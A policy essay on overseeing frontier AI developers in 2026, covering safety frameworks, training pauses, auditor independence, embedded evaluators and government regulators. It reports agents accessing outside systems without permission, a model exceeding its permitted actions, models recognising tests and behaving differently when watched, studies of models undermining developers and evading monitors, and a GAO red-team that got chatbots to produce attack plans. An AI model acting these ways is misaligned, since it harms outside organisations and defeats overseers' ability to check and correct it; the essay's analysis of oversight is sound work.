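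At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a framework stating the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Twelve companies later published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

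These scores measure the quality of the companies' promises, not whether the companies kept them. But most frameworks did not state a tolerable level of risk in numbers or specify the capabilities at which the company would stop development, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken its promises.

In the clearest public dispute about compliance, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Google maintained that it was honouring the commitments. Nobody had the job of deciding who was right, and the White House accord of 2026 does not give anyone that job either.

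### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers have paused some training in the middle of a race, which a sceptic might not have predicted from this evidence. Besides the two-week suspension that followed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

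In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to AP. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed an account that the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

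No law required these decisions, and they delayed the companies' work while rivals continued. They are good evidence that the people in charge take some dangers seriously, but weaker evidence that self-governance will protect outsiders, because most of the pauses followed incidents in which a company's agents had accessed systems without permission. Such incidents expose a company to lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so even one that cared only about profit might have paused to repair its systems.

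The shelving of GPT-6.1 is somewhat better evidence, since the reported reason was a test result and not an attack. But business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, so the cautious decision also made commercial sense. A harder test would be a model that does exactly what its buyers want and mainly endangers other people. Anthropic came closest to passing such a test in April, when it withheld its most capable model from the public, two months after abandoning its pledge to pause. It showed more restraint than many critics expected even though it had weakened its written rule, which suggests that the judgement of a few executives currently matters more than the policies they publish.

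A company's executives can change their minds or be replaced. The pauses also left every important choice with the developers. OpenAI decided which training counted as dangerous, when to stop it, and what would be enough to start again. "Confident" describes how the people who wanted to resume felt, and they had not published a test that their new safeguards had to pass. When the largest training run restarted on 28 August, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had solved the problem or had decided that it could not wait any longer. To find out, someone outside OpenAI would have had to examine the safeguards before the run began.

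## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they examine

AI developers currently choose most of their outside auditors and decide what those auditors may see, so even conscientious auditors have reasons to be lenient. Several arrangements, all of which an outsider can check, determine whether the public can rely on their findings.

### What makes an auditor independent

Like licensed verifiers, auditors face pressure to be lenient when developers can choose who examines them. Payment from developers creates similar pressure, but auditors who refuse it can still have reasons to be lenient. METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

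An auditor's access also depends on how much time it gets. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but received four, and it reduced its testing in response. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 says such work often needs at least 20 business days.

A company can also influence what its auditor publishes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR disclosed both arrangements, so readers can treat its findings with some caution, but they cannot know what METR would have written without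 these conditions.

An auditor that also sells other services to its client risks losing that business if it reports a harsh finding. Someone must also have the power to dismiss the auditor. In AI, a developer rarely needs to dismiss an evaluator formally, because it can decline to invite the evaluator back.

Fixing one of these arrangements may achieve little if the company controls the others. For example, a foundation might pay for an audit while the company still chooses the auditor and decides which records the auditor can read.

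Personal ties are harder to regulate. Only a few dozen organisations do this work worldwide. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and it disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met each other. Auditors can disclose these ties and observe a waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it, but banning such ties completely would exclude many of the people who know what to look for.

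### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

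Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one for two years. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges then visited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

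These repeat visits, called back-checks, can deter false reports even if they cover only some measurements. If each reading has a one in five chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding a check on all of them (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107).

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, or fine airborne dust. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many auditors recorded values just below the limit, which suggests invention more than carelessness. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

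Average pollution in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. This is the more important result if the goal of auditing is to prevent harm. The plants expected the regulator to act on honest reports, so they had a reason to clean up.

The treated plants in the Gujarat experiment received random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the results cannot show how much any one of these reforms would have achieved alone. A nonprofit evaluator that refuses a developer's money has adopted part of one reform, and the experiment does not show that this would be enough.

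### How much carries over to AI

Like the factory auditors, a developer's auditor wants to be hired or invited again. Back-checks would also be possible. A second team could receive the same version of a model and repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests, or reread a sample of the records the auditor relied on.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors able to take the same measurements. A team that specialises in biological weapons cannot simply replace one that studies whether models deceive their developers. There are also so few AI developers that an auditor would soon be assigned to one it had examined before. A public body could still assign auditors, as California's government has suggested, where several teams were qualified.

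Gujarat also had a law that required audits and set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a regulator that could punish violations. AI auditing mostly lacks these. Two competent teams measuring a chimney's emissions with the same instruments would also get roughly the same answer, whereas researchers studying a model may disagree about whether a lie it told in a test shows a dangerous tendency or a misunderstood instruction. A different result on a back-check would therefore not necessarily mean that the first auditor was dishonest.

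### Accountants and rating agencies

Financial auditors can lose their independence when they have other business with a client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work.

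The companies still pay the fees, and their own directors still select the auditor. The oversight board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures overstate the overall failure rate because inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and poor evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But financial auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards, legal liability and an official inspector. AI auditors have hardly any of these, so they are unlikely to do better soon.

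Credit-rating agencies had a worse record before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business to a competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Falling house prices and poor statistical models also contributed, so the conflict of interest does not explain all of the downgrades. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to securities, but the final law referred the idea to regulators for study, and sellers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

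### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei and Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei also said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters. These promises covered access and publication, two of the areas in which evaluators had been weakest, but not who would choose or pay the evaluators.

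Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

Accenture already had a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Since December 2025 the two companies have run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. When NPR asked about the possible conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it. There is no evidence that Faculty would soften a finding, and a large consulting firm may survive the loss of one client more easily than a small nonprofit. But Accenture would have to criticise a company whose products it helps to sell, an arrangement like the one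 Congress restricted after Enron.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, developers may pay evaluators, but payment should not depend on the findings, and funding should continue even if the conclusions are unflattering. Evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, a condition that Accenture appears to fail. Under the letter's conditions, each developer would also admit several organisations and let them disagree publicly. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, be able to speak directly to the company's board, and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

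Some signatories work for nonprofits that compete with Accenture for this role, so they may gain from a rule that excludes the firm. The rule is still sensible because it resembles one accountants have followed for more than 20 years.

The White House accord, signed on 29 September, calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who may conduct them or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from formal qualifications for auditors, but she is right that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

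### Publication rights and three dismissals

The companies were less generous in negotiating the details than in their pledges. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in talks with some of the evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep a right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators until it had established a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

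Anthropic's distinction between supervised and trusted evaluators makes practical sense because a new team may not know which details are sensitive. But a supervised evaluator that hopes to become trusted also has a reason to make its first report easy for the company to approve.

Around the start of October, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. OpenAI said its own inquiry had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

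The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that they say they coordinated outside communications with directors and senior executives. They also say Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

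Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company can legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But an embedded evaluator depends on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out, and those employees have now seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with outsiders. The open letter proposes protecting evaluators from retaliation but contains much less about protecting the staff who talk to them.

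The researchers urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to end its partnerships with outside auditors. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to bring in evaluators.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR study whether people could lose control of AI models, and Transluce develops ways to examine how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations.

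| Assessor | Scope and length | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Samples of the model at different stages, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
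| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own software | Lessons as the work proceeds, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

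The agreements give outsiders evidence they could not get by testing a finished product. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce will be able to read a model's raw chain of thought, the text the model writes while working on a problem. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the access includes source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

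Transluce's access is still less than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more information. Transluce's chief executive had signed, in a personal capacity, the letter asking for access equal to that of senior staff. Two months later his organisation accepted less, which suggests that even a respected evaluator has little bargaining power.

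Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to interview employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

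Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and a conscientious auditor would want to verify an employee's claim anyway. But verifying a claim requires records, and OpenAI decides which ones Apollo can see.

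The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so Transluce could find a similar danger and be unable to report it publicly. However, it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This is much better than an assessor reporting only to the managers whose work it has examined.

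Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. The two organisations hope to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while it negotiates for more access.

Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor, since its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. That may do more for safety than another report, but a firm that helps correct a model is not well placed to judge the result. According to The Information, as cited by thezvi, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still unusual for an auditor to work for a company that recently considered buying it.

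Amodei originally wanted embedded evaluators to check whether developers follow their own safety practices. thezvi observes that none of the four agreements assigns an assessor this task. The projects cover models and the tools for monitoring them, so an assessor could finish its work without learning whether executives had ignored a warning. OpenAI can say that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which commits it to less than Altman's pledge did.

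*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research centre GovAI, had recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every three months. Pilots of six weeks and four months do not meet that standard, but they are a reasonable way to find practical problems, provided that OpenAI renews and expands them even if the first reports are embarrassing.

### The design in *Frontier AI Auditing*

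Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation.

The first level matches best practice at the start of 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The leading developers should soon reach the second, which requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole company. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so for now a determined developer might hide something important even from a good auditor.

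Such labels would help a hospital that wants to buy an AI system, because an audit at present may involve anything from a few days of questioning a finished model to months of work with internal records. OpenAI's November pilots seem to give assessors access to more material than the first level does, but their subjects are too narrow to provide the company-wide view that the second level requires.

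Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as dependence on AI. Auditors would examine computing hardware and management decisions as well as models. They would interview staff and read records of how the company trains its models and makes decisions about them. To protect the most sensitive material, only a few auditors might read it, on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise it for them.

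An audit's conclusions would also become outdated, because a developer may change a model or its safeguards soon after an auditor leaves. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds. Automated monitoring could detect some changes, and a new release or a serious accident would lead to a fresh review.

The safeguards for independence deal with most of the problems Gujarat and the financial industry revealed. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before taking the new job. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming those the company had selected, and the company could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.

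How auditors should be paid is the least settled part of making them independent. Brundage and colleagues say people should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations do not require auditors to be paid centrally. Instead, they recommend increasing demand for good audits by clarifying insurance for AI risks and requiring audits when governments buy AI systems. An insurer that would lose money from a disaster has a reason to want an honest audit, while the developer may not. This helps only if insurers can tell good audits from bad ones, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend that independent bodies assess the auditors.

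### How much developers may keep secret

Developers have serious commercial reasons for confidentiality, besides the risk that a full report would help attackers. An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could pass valuable methods to a competitor, even unintentionally. Technology companies routinely restrict what their suppliers can disclose, and developers that plan to sell shares have a lot to lose from a leak.

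Measures under discussion in October included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both would weaken the evaluation. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague listening. An evaluator restricted to one developer cannot compare it with others and becomes more dependent on that developer. Keeping separate teams for different developers within one evaluation organisation might reduce leaks with less harm to the evaluation, although the teams could then share less of what they learn.

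Redactions are harder to judge because a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method causes a model to hide its mistakes. The method may be commercially valuable, but readers cannot assess the finding without knowing something about the method. If the developer alone decides what to remove, it can weaken the evidence without disputing the conclusion.

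Some compromises limit that power. The open letter would restrict redactions to critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and would limit how long a company could delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the pilot's terms, OpenAI cannot remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also describe how a redaction affects its conclusions, so readers would know that evidence is missing but not what it was.

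A columnist in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, while the public version records the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any major disagreement. This would work well for details that could help an attacker, but the reviewer would find it harder to decide how much commercial damage a company should accept so that the public can understand a risk. The arrangement would still be fairer than the current one, because neither the company nor the evaluator would judge its own claim. The reviewer would also need authority over both of them, which a voluntary contract could provide only while the developer kept renewing it.

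### What an honest audit can miss

Even a fully independent auditor could give a developer a misleadingly good result, because the methods for testing AI are weak. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results are a good guide to a model's behavior in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem grows when evaluators test several agents working together instead of a single model, because many more things can affect the outcome.

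Some of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 tasks and it never tries to escape its restrictions. If its true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.050), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. But at a rate just under that limit, a model that performs a million tasks a day could fail almost 3,000 times daily. More tests without a failure would lower the limit, but short testing periods make them hard to run.

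This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Models increasingly recognise tests and may change their behaviour to pass them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. If he is right, more clean test results may add little. An auditor would need evidence from ordinary internal use, which is one reason access to a developer's records matters so much.

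Auditors also struggle to read all that evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

Testing can still produce useful knowledge. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing goals that extend far beyond it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer, that demanding tests do not provoke this behaviour, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning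 behind it.

A single counterexample could refute any of the first three claims, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Current audits are therefore better at finding reasons for a developer to stop than at showing that it is safe to continue.

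## Whether governments are able and fit to oversee the companies

A government can use laws and courts to force a developer to accept oversight, while an auditor without that power can be refused. Legal power helps the public only if officials understand what the developer gives them, and it becomes dangerous if they use it to help friendly companies or punish critics. More funding can make an agency more capable without making it more honest.

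### Public testers in Washington, London and Brussels

The United States tests frontier models through CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

| Body | Power over developers | Access to models | Work in 2026 |
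|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None | Voluntary | Tested models but stopped publishing its reports in June |
| AISI (UK) | None of its own | Voluntary, often before release | Found flaws that developers acknowledged at launch |
| AI Office (EU) | Can demand information; the Commission can impose fines | Can evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are inadequate | Sent its first formal requests for information |

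CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kornbluh compares this with the $2.1 billion she says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the FDA also inspects factories and monitors thousands of medicines already on sale. Britain's AISI, whose job is much closer to CAISI's, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts AISI's funding at about eight times CAISI's. Matching Britain would therefore require a budget of $60 million to $80 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give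 CAISI $20 million, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

The spending on Britain's AISI seems to produce results. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so this is only rough evidence of how good its testers are. But AISI, like private evaluators, depends on developers' goodwill for access.

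The American government has more power than CAISI's position suggests, although it does not always use its own experts. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier but had little influence. The decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A larger budget would not have given CAISI more influence, because the people deciding had no duty to consider its findings or explain why they disagreed.

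### What the EU has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them before the end of the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

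These requests may not have obliged companies to answer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

A developer with inadequate safeguards can face a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, that would be up to €1.5 billion.

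In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had attacked other organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because the models were still being tested and not yet on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Courts may have to decide whether that interpretation is correct. Even if it is, the Office could act on a dangerous test only after the developer had failed to contain the model.

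### Lobbying, jobs and government contracts

Even a capable agency can be captured by the industry it regulates. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one that dropped the duty of care, the ban on algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's impact. MacCleery (2026) writes in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to gut the original law.

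MacCleery has campaigned for consumer safeguards for 25 years. A count of lobbyists measures the industry's effort more than its influence. Colorado had also faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, so legislators may have been afraid of losing in court. Technology companies do not always get what they want from legislators. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

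Less visibly, campaign money may discourage politicians from proposing rules that donors dislike. MacCleery cites a New York Times analysis that found 300 billionaires and their close relatives gave more than $3 billion in the 2024 federal elections, or 19 per cent of all contributions. Those donors came from many industries, so the figure doesn't measure how much influence AI companies gained, only how much wealthy people can spend on politics.

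An official's decision about a single company attracts less attention than a vote in the Senate. The Commerce Department, which would regulate developers under several of the federal bills, spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the investigation continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department's agents, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. The Democrats have not proved capture, but the case shows why a regulator should have to record its contacts with companies and explain why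 it drops an investigation.

Public agencies also hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants specialists to join CAISI for "tours of duty", because they can earn much more in the private sector. This would bring in current knowledge, but someone who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it. Paul Christiano led work on alignment at OpenAI before he became CAISI's head of AI safety, and by late November Kornbluh was describing him as a member of OpenAI's board. There is no evidence that he favoured the company, and he has warned publicly that AI could take over within a year. Waiting periods would reduce the risk in such moves but would make public jobs harder to fill.

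Governments also buy from the companies they might regulate. The US military has used Anthropic's models in operations, and an executive order of 29 September put an AI chatbot on America.gov, the federal website for public services, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If a regulator ordered a developer to stop providing a model, other agencies might lose a tool they relied on and press the regulator to reconsider. A government could reduce that pressure by using several suppliers and practising how to switch between them.

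### Presidential control over the regulator

To protect regulation from short-term politics, Congress let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that, after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss the head of a new AI regulator for blocking a friend's model, or for refusing to block an opponent's.

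CAISI's recent history gives some idea of what that would mean. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says this happened after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic. A director's ties to a developer are a reasonable concern, but the same administration had given its top AI policy jobs to two technology investors. Burns's successor left after three months.

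In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press in the autumn that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think reporting to the White House could bring CAISI more money and attention. But developers don't have to obey CAISI, so much of its influence depends on whether outsiders can read and trust its findings.

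Congress has investigators whom the president does not direct. In November the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported that its staff had posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Each took less than 12 hours, according to Kornbluh. The office cannot order a developer to fix anything, but its report gave the public evidence that did not pass through the White House. Congressional committees can also demand documents and testimony without the president's signature, and Democrats have promised to do so when they take control in January.

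### Gadinis's standards board

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a new federal agency would be the wrong solution. He argues that developers already have elaborate internal procedures, many of which the EU copied into its AI Act. Microsoft, for instance, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses since 2019, and after one review it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies lack a common written standard and auditors who check whether each of them has met it.

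He would copy the way accountants set international standards. Their professional bodies founded a standards committee in 1973 and ran it themselves for about 25 years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants replaced it with a board whose full-time members gave up their jobs at firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

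A president could not dismiss the members of such a board for publishing inconvenient safety test results. The board could also keep working through a change of government, and other countries could adopt its standards without taking orders from the US government.

But part of this independence came from government pressure. The accountants reformed their club because a powerful regulator refused to accept it. According to Gadinis, that regulator now answers to the president, who could use its veto to keep critics off the board. Giving several countries a veto each would not prevent this, because any one of them could still block a critic. Requiring several authorities to agree before blocking a candidate would protect the board better.

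A standards board would also have a weaker democratic mandate than an agency. A president who controls an agency has at least won an election and must defend the agency's record, while voters cannot remove an expert paid by a private foundation. This matters little when accountants decide how a company should record a lease, but much more if a board decides how much risk of catastrophe to allow from a model. A legislature could make that decision itself and leave only the tests to the board. Someone would still have to enforce the standards, and in the United States that would often be an official the president can dismiss.

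### A state that escapes its own checks

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders. A president who wanted to spy on his opponents would need staff to read their messages, and some of them might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. AI agents could do much of that work with only a few people in charge. The fear is that a government with reliable agents could ignore courts and elections more easily, because it would depend less on people who might disobey it.

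A model that reliably follows its owner's instructions is less likely to break into a hospital's computers by accident, but it is also more useful to an official with an illegal plan. Better alignment therefore would not remove the danger of government misuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense was partly about whether a supplier could refuse to let the government use its models for mass surveillance.

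So far this argument is about what could happen. The agents of 2026 exceed their instructions often enough to be risky to use in a conspiracy, and a government that depends on private developers can't yet act entirely in secret. But Trump has put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy and executive discretion. Such secrecy would make it harder for judges and voters to discover abuse.

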